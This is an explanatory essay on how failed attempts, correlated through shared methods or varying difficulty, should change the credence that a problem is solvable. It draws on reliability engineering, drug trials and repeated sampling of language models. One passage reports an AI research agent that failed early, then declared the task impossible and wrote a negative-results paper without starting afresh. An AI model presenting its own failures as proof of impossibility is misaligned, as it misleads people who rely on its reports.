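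After ten failures in one family, an eleventh lowers the odds that the problem is solvable by about 0.25%, while a failure in a new family lowers them by 20%. New families are often less promising, since researchers tend to start with their best ideas, but a failure in one can be stronger evidence even if the family wasn't very promising. After five failures in the first family, a failure in a new one is stronger evidence than a sixth in the first, as long as the new family had at least a 7% chance of being workable and, if workable, the same 0.4 chance of success per attempt.

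#### Shared methods and unknown difficulty together

So far p has been known, but in practice people are usually unsure about both the method and the difficulty of the problem, and both kinds of uncertainty weaken the update. Suppose p is either 0.7 or 0.1, with equal probability, and is the same for every family because it reflects the difficulty of the problem. The average is still 0.4. Ten failures in ten families now leave the credence that the problem is solvable at 0.55, and ten failures in one family leave it at 0.70.

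The gap between ten families of methods and one was 0.37 when the difficulty was known. Here it is 0.15, because someone who suspects that the problem is very hard already expects many failures, whatever the methods. Trying more families adds most to the evidence when people have a fair idea of what a good method could achieve.

### Why correlation is not enough

A single estimate of how closely the attempts are correlated can't replace the families as a basis for adjusting the update. Two sets of attempts can have the same chance of success and the same correlation between every pair, and still call for very different conclusions.

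In the one-family version of the running example, two attempts both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.08. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.2², or 0.04. Dividing the difference by 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of a single attempt, gives a correlation of 0.25.

The beta-binomial distribution can produce the same correlation. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes it as a binomial distribution whose success probability itself follows a Beta distribution. Its correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), so we need a = 0.6 and b = 2.4 for an average of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.25. The probability of n failures is then

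(2.4/3) × (3.4/4) × (4.4/5) × …

with n factors. The same arithmetic describes a problem of unknown difficulty. Here the unknown chance belongs to a common method, which may be anything from nearly useless to excellent but is never completely useless.

A popular shortcut replaces n correlated attempts with an "effective number" of independent ones, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between attempts. If r = 0.25, ten attempts count as 3.1 independent ones, and no number of attempts counts as more than four.

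| Model, all with chance 0.2 and correlation 0.25 | Likelihood of ten failures | Credence, n = 10 | Credence, n = 100 | Credence, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Effective-number shortcut | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

After ten failures, the choice of model changes the credence that the problem is solvable by 0.08, but after a hundred it determines whether that credence is above or below one half.

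In both the one-family and the beta-binomial model, the first attempt fails with probability 0.8, and the second fails with probability 0.85 if the first did. The success rate and the correlation determine these two numbers but none of the later ones. After ten failures, the next attempt fails with probability 0.998 in the one-family model and 0.954 in the beta-binomial, so an eleventh failure is almost no evidence in the first model but still some evidence in the second. As n grows, the likelihood of n failures in a row tends to 0.5 in the one-family model. In the beta-binomial, it falls towards zero roughly in proportion to n^(−0.6), in line with Davidson's finding that a Beta prior comes to behave like a Pareto prior with α equal to a.

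The same mathematics applies when lenders estimate how many borrowers will default together. In the models that *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) examines, borrowers default independently given a shared, random probability of default. The joint distribution then depends on all the moments of that probability (its average, the average of its square, of its cube and so on). For attempts, the probability of n failures is the average of the nth power of the chance of failure. The correlation gives only the average square, so it does not determine the probability of a hundred failures.

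Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, calculated the full range of outcomes compatible with a given chance of default and a given correlation among 100 interchangeable borrowers. With a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of 1/6, the number of defaults that a lender can be 99% sure of not exceeding can be anywhere from 2 to 55. Under the beta-binomial model, it is 29.

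We can do the same for the running example, assuming that the attempts have a common unknown chance of success and are otherwise independent. No other model with the same success rate and correlation makes a long run of failures more probable than the one-family model does. In the model that makes such a run least probable, the common method has a 6% chance of being infallible and otherwise succeeds 15% of the time. Ten failures would then leave the credence at 0.43, and a hundred would leave it near zero. So someone who knows only the success rate and the correlation can place the credence between 0.43 and 0.67 after ten failures, and between 0 and 0.67 after a hundred.

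The shortcut was made for a different kind of problem, where it gives the right precision for the average of several equally correlated measurements of a quantity. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such problems in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and showed that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, often surprisingly few. Their general lesson applies to failed attempts, but the formula does not. For two attempts, a correlation of 0.25 makes the probability that both fail exactly 0.68, while the shortcut gives 0.70. The shortcut's close agreement with the one-family model at n = 10 is a coincidence of these numbers.

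### Common causes in engineering

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because a backup helps little if whatever disables the main system also disables the backup. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, perhaps the most widely used approach is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to common causes that disable every component at once, and treats the rest as independent.

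Take two sensors, either of which can do the job alone. Let λ be the failure rate of each sensor and τ the time between tests that would reveal a failure. The average probability that both are out of action is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

If λτ is 0.01 and there are no common causes, this comes to about 0.00003. If only one failure in twenty has a common cause, it rises to 0.00028, more than eight times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Adding more sensors shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, just as adding attempts in one family doesn't change 1 − v.

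Applied to attempts, the beta-factor model is the same as the one-family model. A failed attempt in the running example has a common cause with probability 0.5/0.8, so β is 0.625. Engineers usually work with much smaller values. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives between 1% and 10% for sensors. But even a β of 0.1 matters if there are enough attempts. Compared with treating attempts as independent, it would raise the credence in the running example from 0.30 to 0.39 after ten failures, and from less than one in a billion to 0.24 after a hundred.

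Rausand and Lundteigen split a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that root cause. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and environment. In research, a false assumption can be the root cause of ten groups' failures only if a coupling factor, such as a shared textbook, software package or supervisor, led all ten to adopt it. An onlooker can look for coupling factors without knowing which assumption is false.

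The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component, which is often too strong. Someone may get around a bad shared assumption by luck, or use a shared tool in a way that avoids its main weakness. Rausand and Lundteigen also list more flexible models, such as the alpha-factor model, in which a common cause can disable some components and spare others. These models need more data because they require estimates of how often a cause disables two components, three components and so on.

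### Correlated drug projects

Drug development is closer to research on an open problem. Each project is an attempt, most of them fail, and investors care how likely they are to fail together. In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah simulated a fund that buys 23 early-stage projects for rare diseases, partly with money raised from bonds. Earlier studies of such funds had treated the projects as independent, but Lo and Siah linked them with a single-factor Gaussian copula. Roughly, this model gives each project a hidden score that depends partly on a random factor common to all projects and partly on a random factor specific to that project. A project succeeds if its score is above a threshold. The threshold determines each project's chance of success, and the weight on the common factor determines how strongly the projects' outcomes are correlated.

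As the assumed correlation rose from 0 to 0.4, the fund's expected annual return fell only from 11.9% to 10.3%, but the chance of default on its riskier bonds rose from 0.20% to 0.87%. Correlation affects the average result much less than it affects the chance that nearly everything fails. That chance determines how surprising a long run of failures should be, so a field's ordinary success rate is a poor guide to it.

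Lo and Siah used a correlation of 0.20 in their main simulation because they found no historical estimates. If the hidden scores in the running example had that correlation, ten failures would leave the credence at about 0.47 and a hundred would leave it at about 0.02. This kind of common factor can make success very unlikely but never impossible, so if the problem is solvable, the probability that every attempt fails approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

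The simulation also gives every pair of projects the same correlation, whereas real projects form clusters. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, counted 47,546 drugs aimed at 3,464 biological targets, the molecules or processes in the body that drugs are meant to affect. That is an average of 13.7 drugs per target. Drugs with the same target are a natural method family, because they will all fail if the target plays no important part in the disease. Conter and Ion found that approval rates cluster by target. But when they drew 20 drugs at random from the whole database, the chance that none was approved was below 1%, compared with 79% for a single drug. The chance would be about the same if the 20 outcomes were independent, since 0.79²⁰ is 0.009. Clustering hardly affects a random draw because few of the drugs share a target, but it would matter a great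 deal if all 20 did.

### Families within families

Families can also have something in common. Ten groups may use ten different techniques that all depend on one assumption about the problem. To describe this, let u be the probability that the assumption holds if the problem is solvable, and let v now be the probability that a family is workable if the assumption holds. The likelihood of failure is then

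1 − u + u(1 − v + v(1 − p)^k)^m

and it can never fall below 1 − u, however many families people try.

In the running example, take u = 0.8, v = 0.625 and p = 0.4. Each family still has a 0.5 chance of being workable, and each attempt still has a 0.2 chance of success. Ten failures in ten different families now leave the credence that the problem is solvable at 0.50, compared with 0.30 if the families had nothing in common. A hundred failures in a hundred families leave it at 0.44, but someone who missed the assumption would consider the problem almost certainly unsolvable.

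The correlation between attempts in different families is only 0.06 in this example, which few people would notice. It has a large effect because it comes entirely from cases in which all the attempts fail together. An observer should therefore consider how likely it is that one mistake undermined every attempt, even if the attempts look different and their results seem almost unrelated.

Trials of cancer drugs that block the insulin-like growth factor-1 receptor, or IGF-1R, shared methods at several levels. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, found 16 such drugs, which companies and universities had tested in 183 cancer trials with more than 12,000 patients. None was approved as a cancer treatment. Many of the trials shared a drug with other trials, all 16 drugs had the same target, and the companies relied on experiments with human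 tumours implanted in animals to choose the drugs. Jentzsch and colleagues reviewed 62 published results of such experiments and found that in half of them the drug had slowed tumour growth by less than 50%. They suggest that these results should have raised doubts about the target, and that the animal models may be poor predictors.

Other researchers have blamed a different common cause. *The Role of the Insulin/IGF System in Cancer* reports that several specialists think the target was sound but the trials were badly designed, for example because they didn't use biomarkers to select the patients most likely to benefit. Jentzsch and colleagues, however, cite a review according to which most of the trials did use biomarkers. The cause matters because a bad target would discredit the 16 drugs, whereas bad animal models would also cast doubt on many other cancer drugs, and badly designed trials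 would leave the target nearly as promising as before.

The 16 failures are weaker evidence of a common cause than they appear, because a long run of failures can happen by chance when success is rare. Conter and Ion put the chance of approval for a cancer drug that enters human trials at 8.4%. If each of the 16 had that chance independently, all of them would fail about a quarter of the time.

### When later attempts learn from earlier ones

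Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that makes each failure more informative. This happens when people cross equally promising methods off a list, as in the example of the desk drawers.

Learning has a similar effect. Suppose the chance of success in the running example starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 after each failure because people find out what went wrong. The tenth attempt has a 0.38 chance, so its failure reduces the odds by 38% instead of 20%. After ten failures, the credence is 0.11.

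Part of that drop occurs because the attempts are better on average. If the chance rises from 0.11 to 0.29 in equal steps, so that the average stays at 0.2, ten failures leave the credence at 0.30, the same as without learning. After five failures, though, the credence is 0.64 with learning and 0.57 without. When people are learning, an onlooker should therefore give less weight to early failures and more to late ones.

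Even with learning, failures within a single family can lower the credence only so far. Suppose all ten attempts belong to one family with v = 0.5, and p climbs from 0.4 to 0.85 as people master the method. The credence after ten failures is still 0.67, because getting better at a method helps only if the method is workable. To lower the credence further, people have to learn that the method is at fault and try another one.

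Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, looked for learning in three sets of records: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the start-ups that venture capitalists funded between 1970 and 2016, and 170,350 terrorist attacks. They compared the first attempt in a run of failures with the last failure before a success. The later attempt was better in all three, although the evidence was weaker for start-ups (p = 0.06). Yet the runs of failures were longer than chance would predict, even though improvement should make them shorter.

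To explain this, Yin and colleagues propose a model in which every attempt has many components, and for each one people either make a new version or reuse the best one from their recent attempts. People who draw on enough past attempts keep improving, while those who draw on too few keep replacing components that were already good. Reuse preserves good components, but it can also leave people with a mediocre version for a long time. Learning from earlier attempts therefore makes later ones share more of their method.

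In this model, the lengths of the runs follow a Weibull distribution in which each failure makes the next more likely. The probability of at least n failures falls roughly as e^(−(n/c)^s), where c sets the scale and the shape s is below 1. If s were 0.5 and the first attempt had a 0.2 chance of success, the likelihood of ten failures would be 0.49 and the credence that the problem is solvable would be 0.66, almost the same as with ten attempts in one family. Winning a grant differs from solving a problem, so these data cannot be used to estimate s for research. But they show that a long run of failures need not be surprising even when attempts improve.

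### What to estimate and which mistakes cost most

Each model requires different judgements, and each has a characteristic way of going wrong.

| Model | What someone has to estimate | Most damaging mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Method families | The number of families, the chance that each is workable (v), and the chance per attempt if it is (p) | Counting one family as many |
| Nested families | The same, plus the chance that the common assumption holds (u) | Overlooking the assumption |
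| Beta-factor | The share of failures with a common cause | Setting a small share to zero |
| Beta-binomial or common factor | The average chance of success and the correlation | Using the model when the method may be completely useless |
| Learning | How the chance of success changes after each failure | Mistaking repetition for improvement |

In the family model, it matters most to estimate carefully how likely the method was to be workable at all if the search was narrow, and how good each attempt was (p) if it was broad. After ten failures in one family, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the credence only from 0.69 to 0.67. When the ten failures are spread across ten families, the same change lowers it from 0.58 to 0.02.

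Treating attempts as independent when they are not is the most harmful mistake, because its effect grows with every failure. If a hundred attempts all belonged to one family, the credence should be 0.67, but someone who took them to be independent would put it below one in a billion. The reverse mistake distorts the likelihood just as much, but it leaves the credence at 0.67, where new evidence can still correct it. Four failures in new families would bring it below a half. Someone who considers a solution practically impossible has no reason to try new families, and so may never discover the mistake.

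Welsh (2014), in a *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area where it lay as already searched and ruled it out. Stone and colleagues estimate that not using Bayesian methods to plan the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year.

Overestimating dependence is also harmful, especially if people treat a high credence that the problem is solvable as a reason to continue with the same method. Jentzsch and colleagues estimate that the IGF-1R trials cost more than $1.6 billion. In the running example, after ten failures in one family, an eleventh attempt in that family has less than a 0.2% chance of success, while an attempt in a new family has a 13% chance.

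When nobody knows how much the attempts had in common, averaging the likelihoods from several models is safer than choosing one. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the attempts in the running example were independent and gives the other 10% to the one-family model. After ten failures, their credence that the problem is solvable is 0.37, only a little above the 0.30 for independent attempts. After a hundred, it is 0.17, and nearly all of that comes from the one-family model.

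## How dependent attempts are when it has been measured

Researchers can measure dependence by giving many solvers the same tasks, with known answers, and comparing how often attempts fail together with how often they would if they were independent. Software engineers did this in the 1980s with programs that people had written separately to the same specification. Language models have since made it easy, because a researcher can run one on the same problem thousands of times. In both cases, the attempts were strongly dependent.

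### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every version had passed 200 trial inputs, Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126.

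Voting still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the average group of three versions was about ten times as reliable as the average single version, although some groups were worse than some single versions.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial inputs. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed on the million test inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

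Much of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. These programs form a single method family, whatever language they are written in. Among the programs that failed at least once, there were 146 pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting in groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, apparently the ones that exposed the shared mistake.

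### Difficulty that varies from task to task

Programs can also fail together without any shared mistake. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this will happen even if every programmer works in complete isolation. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For any given input, two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

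P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Because the variance is never negative, they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare and harder. A random program fails on a random input with probability 0.0058, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on the same input with probability 0.000034. The actual probability is 0.0037, over a hundred times higher. Once one program has failed, another fails on the same input with probability 0.64, because the input must be one of the hard ones.

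The formula also covers a single problem of unknown difficulty, if an onlooker's beliefs about the difficulty replace the mix of inputs. In the version of the running example where each attempt's chance of success was either 0.35 or 0.05, the chance of failure was 0.65 or 0.95. The variance of that chance is 0.0225, so two attempts both fail with probability 0.6625, rather than the 0.64 expected if they were independent. The difference is small for two attempts, but after ten failures the same dependence left the credence that the problem is solvable at 0.55 instead of 0.30.

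Littlewood and colleagues stress that θ depends on how people develop the programs, so it reflects shared methods as well as the difficulty of the input. If most programmers have learned the same wrong formula for circles, inputs that involve circles will have a high θ, even if a different formula would make them easy. The variance of θ therefore combines the two effects, and we cannot separate them by counting joint failures.

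#### Methods with different weaknesses

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 by giving each method its own θ. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A are mostly easy for B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

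This changes the answer a good deal in the running example. Suppose a solvable problem is equally likely to be of two kinds. An attempt with method A has a 0.35 chance of success on the first kind and 0.05 on the second, and for method B the chances are reversed. Before anyone has tried, every attempt still has a 0.2 chance. Ten failures with method A alone leave the credence that the problem is solvable at 0.55, as before. Five failures with each method have a likelihood of 0.09 if the problem is solvable, and leave the credence at 0.26. This is lower than the 0.30 for ten independent attempts because one of the methods should have had a fair chance on either kind of problem.

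Such a strong result is probably rare. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Even without that assumption, if one success is enough and the methods are otherwise equally good, it is best to spread the attempts as evenly as possible, so five attempts with three methods should be split two, two and one. But adding a different method that is much worse can do more harm than good.

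### Sampling one language model many times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can make many different attempts at the same problem. The usual measure of success is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem on which each sample succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, for several models with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. If every bug had the same independent 15.9% chance of being solved by each sample, 250 samples would almost certainly solve all of them, but 44% remained unsolved.

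In the same experiments, all eight models of the Pythia family failed every problem in a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B, about a sixth the size of the largest Pythia model, solved 7.1% of those problems with the same number of samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Pythia's repeated failures on the problems Gemma solved were evidence of Pythia's limits, but they provided almost no evidence about whether those problems were solvable.

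#### A tail of very hard problems

Brown and colleagues also found that −log(coverage) often falls roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. (When coverage is high, −log(coverage) is close to the fraction of problems still unsolved.) Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noted that this is odd, because the chance that all k samples fail on any one problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power of k. They checked 128 mathematics problems and found that this chance did shrink exponentially on each one.

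The explanation is how p varies between problems. Easy problems are solved within a few samples, leaving problems with very small p, whose failure rates fall exponentially but extremely slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). A Beta distribution has this shape, with b equal to its parameter a.

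From this we can work out what to expect of a problem that has resisted k samples. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. The expected chance per sample is then about b/k, and the chance that another k samples will include a success is about

1 − 2^(−b)

This is the rule for Cotton-Barratt's Pareto prior, with b in place of α. If b is 0.5 and 1,000 samples have failed to solve a problem, the expected chance of success per sample is 0.0005, and the probability that at least one of another 1,000 samples will solve it is 0.29.

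All this assumes that no problem has a chance of exactly zero. If some do, coverage levels off below 100%. Researchers cannot rule out a small group of such problems even if the curve still looks like a power law at the largest k, because they cannot measure a chance much below one over the number of samples.

### When more samples stop helping

*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems with known answers. One run solved 29% of the problems and all 32 together solved 46%, with the total levelling off as runs were added. A separate set of 16 runs used ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web. From the published counts we can calculate how many of the remaining unsolved problems each doubling of the number of runs solved.

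| Runs | Unsolved problems that GPT-5 then solved | Unsolved problems that ChatGPT Agent then solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| 4 to 8 | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 8 to 16 | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 16 to 32 | 2.5% | – |

With a power-law tail, these percentages would settle at a constant value. GPT-5's fell by two thirds, which suggests that it had practically no chance of solving most of the remaining problems.

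Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 100 more times on each. All the runs failed. This rules out the possibility that many of the unsolved problems needed only a few more tries, but it is weak evidence about any one problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, where the model gets each step right half the time. One run then succeeds with probability 1/1,024, and an even chance of at least one success takes 709 runs. A model with that chance would fail 132 times in a row with probability 0.88.

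Changing the solver helped more. Epoch AI's 127 runs, across all models, together solved 57% of the problems. ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14 of the 139 problems that the other 111 runs had all missed, while GPT-5's 32 runs solved just one of the 126 that everything else had missed. Epoch AI attributes ChatGPT Agent's lead to web search, since some of the problems depend on obscure results that can be looked up. If so, a new tool gave ChatGPT Agent a method that the other models could not use, however often they tried. But Epoch AI also sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved by at least two of them, so models from different companies mostly succeeded on the same problems.

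Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited further runs of these 2025 models would solve less than 70% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems.

Some of the apparent failures may also have been correct answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The earlier analysis had allowed for an error rate of 10%. A faulty answer key makes attempts look dependent because every correct answer to the problem is marked wrong.

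### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models may both miss a question because it is hard, but difficulty does not so easily explain why they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

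Sharing a developer or architecture explains only part of this agreement. In the second dataset, two models of average accuracy with different developers and basic architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a developer added 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 8. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. Someone who counts the best models from several companies as separate method families may therefore be counting too many.

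Agreement on errors is better evidence of a common method than joint failure is, but it does not prove one. A question may have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others and would attract any solver who found the question hard. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, since models that gave the correct answer would be counted as agreeing on a wrong one.

#### Changing the model or the prompt

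*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making attempts differ. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The prompts were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. For each pair of programs, the researchers counted the tests on which both failed, then calculated how many standard deviations this count was above the number expected if failures were independent.

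The average was 2.04, and it hardly depended on the prompt. Pairs with the same type of prompt scored only 0.03 higher than pairs with different types, whereas pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models. Asking a model to be unconventional did not, on the whole, lead it to fail on different tests. When Nogueira and colleagues let five programs vote, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have brought. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24%.

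These scores partly reflect Eckhardt and Lee's variance, because the calculation treats the tests for a problem as equally hard. The researchers reduced this effect by scoring unusual inputs separately, such as the largest ones allowed. The average score on those inputs was 3.39. Part of the increase arises because there were about twice as many of these tests, and the same degree of overlap scores higher with more tests.

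In other kinds of work, models seem to overlap less. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise the problem in a piece of professional work without a hint. On 110 of the 223 tasks, all eight of the best models failed. The other 113 were each passed by at least one model, most often by exactly one (44 tasks). Chance could produce much of this pattern even if the models did not differ in ability. If all eight had the same 10% chance of passing a task, exactly one would pass it 38% of the time.

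#### Making one model's attempts more varied

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty that makes a single model's attempts less alike by pushing its samples away from one another. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty led the model to solve at least once 54% of the 61 problems it had never solved without it. On MATH, a harder set, the gain on such problems was only 17%. Fresh samples without the penalty would probably have solved some of these problems too, since a model can fail several times on a problem that it sometimes solves.

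*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trains a model to give more varied answers. On three sets of programming problems, this raised coverage with 100 or more samples by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points, and the trained model solved some problems that the original had not. The training gave no information about which answers were correct, so this gain is good evidence that the original model's failures came partly from repetition.

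### From benchmarks to research problems

Benchmarks provide an estimate of how likely a set of attempts is to fail on a solvable problem, a probability that observers usually have to guess. Benchmark problems have known answers, so the fraction that no attempt in the set solves directly estimates this probability for problems of that type.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that a new problem is solvable, and thinks that, if it is, it resembles the problems in FrontierMath. GPT-5 then fails on it 32 times. GPT-5 left 54% of the FrontierMath problems unsolved after 32 runs, so the likelihood of 32 failures if the problem is solvable is 0.54, and the credence should fall to 0.68. If the other 95 runs fail as well, the likelihood is 0.43 and the credence is 0.63. Someone who knew only that GPT-5 solves 29% of such problems in one run, and treated the runs as independent, would put the likelihood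 of the 32 failures at 0.71³², and their credence would drop below one in ten thousand.

Errors in the benchmark make these figures too high, but we can put a limit on how much. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 problems from this part of FrontierMath. Even if GPT-5 had failed on all of them, it would still have failed on 28 of the other 162. The likelihood of failure after 32 runs would then be 0.17 and the credence 0.41, which is still thousands of times higher than independence implies.

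The weak point is the assumption that the new problem resembles the benchmark. Most FrontierMath problems take a specialist hours or days, and their writers already had an answer. Problems that have been open for decades are much harder as a group, so a model's failure on one is less surprising and should be weaker evidence that it is unsolvable. Other benchmarks leave out the most relevant problems. Nogueira and colleagues, for example, removed 824 of their 1,651 problems before measuring anything because too few programs came close to solving them.

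Open problems also lack the answer key that some of these measurements depend on. Most failed research does not end in an answer, so nobody can calculate how often two research groups reach the same wrong one. To judge how dependent the attempts are, an observer has to compare the ideas behind them and where they failed.

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no contact with one another, and a model's samples are separate draws, but researchers read about one another's failures. They may then avoid a method that has failed, making their attempts less alike than these measurements suggest, or concentrate on the method that came closest, making their attempts more alike.

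## Telling a bad method from a hard problem

When every attempt has failed, the methods may be bad or the problem may be hard, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an AI agent that failed in its early attempts to build a detector, then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a negative-results paper. The set-up may partly explain this, because it required a paper and didn't let the agent abstain. But the agent never started afresh, though it could have done so by giving the task to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

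Wu's economic model of problem solving, in which difficulty is the only link between attempts, shows how much to blame failure on the method and how much on the problem. Some of its other conclusions are surprising. For example, a very long run of failures can leave the solver's opinion of the problem where it started.

### Flawed approaches and slow ones

In Wu's model, each approach is valid with probability v₀, and the problem is either easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of λ_E per unit of effort if the problem is easy, and at a lower rate, λ_H, if it is hard. At a rate of 2, for example, a valid approach takes half a unit of effort on average to succeed.

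The probability that K units of effort on one approach bring no success is

S(K) = 1 − v₀ + v₀e^(−λK)

This is the family formula for a single family, with continuous effort in place of separate attempts.

Write S_E for this probability if the problem is easy, S_H if it is hard, and δ₀ for the initial credence that it is hard. If the solver has spent K units on each of N approaches without success, Bayes' rule gives the credence that the problem is hard:

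δ₀S_H(K)^N / [δ₀S_H(K)^N + (1 − δ₀)S_E(K)^N]

One of Wu's examples uses v₀ = 0.5, δ₀ = 0.5, λ_E = 2 and λ_H = 1. One unit of effort then fails with probability 0.57 if the problem is easy and 0.68 if it is hard, so failure raises the credence in "hard" from 0.50 to 0.55. The table gives the credence after other amounts of failed effort.

| Effort on each approach | 1 approach | 5 approaches | 20 approaches |
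|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Each additional approach that fails raises the probability that the problem is hard, but longer failed work on the same approaches raises it only at first and then lowers it. A solver who has failed after spending one unit of effort on each of five approaches should be fairly confident that the problem is hard. After five units on each, the solver should be almost as unsure as at the start.

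This happens because flaws in all five approaches explain a long failure better than difficulty does. Before the solver begins, the probability that all five are flawed is 1 in 32. It rises to 0.30 after one unit of failed effort on each approach, and to 0.98 after five units on each. A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so once the solver is nearly sure that all five are flawed, their failure is no evidence about the difficulty.

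After enough failure on one approach, further failure on it raises the probability that the problem is easy. Suppose the solver has spent two units on one approach without success. If the problem is easy, a valid approach would almost certainly have worked by now, so the probability that this one is valid is only 0.02. If the problem is hard, that probability is 0.12. A valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem, but success in the next moment is still more than three times as likely on a hard one. Another moment of failure is therefore slightly more likely if the problem is easy. With these numbers, further failure starts to raise the probability of an easy problem after 0.88 units.

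The credence in "hard" after a fixed amount of failed effort therefore depends heavily on how the solver divided that effort. After five units of failure, it is 0.50 if they all went into one approach, 0.72 if they went into five, and 0.83 if they went into ten. Trying many approaches briefly is the better way to learn whether a problem is hard, although it may not be the quickest way to solve it.

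### When "hard" means impossible

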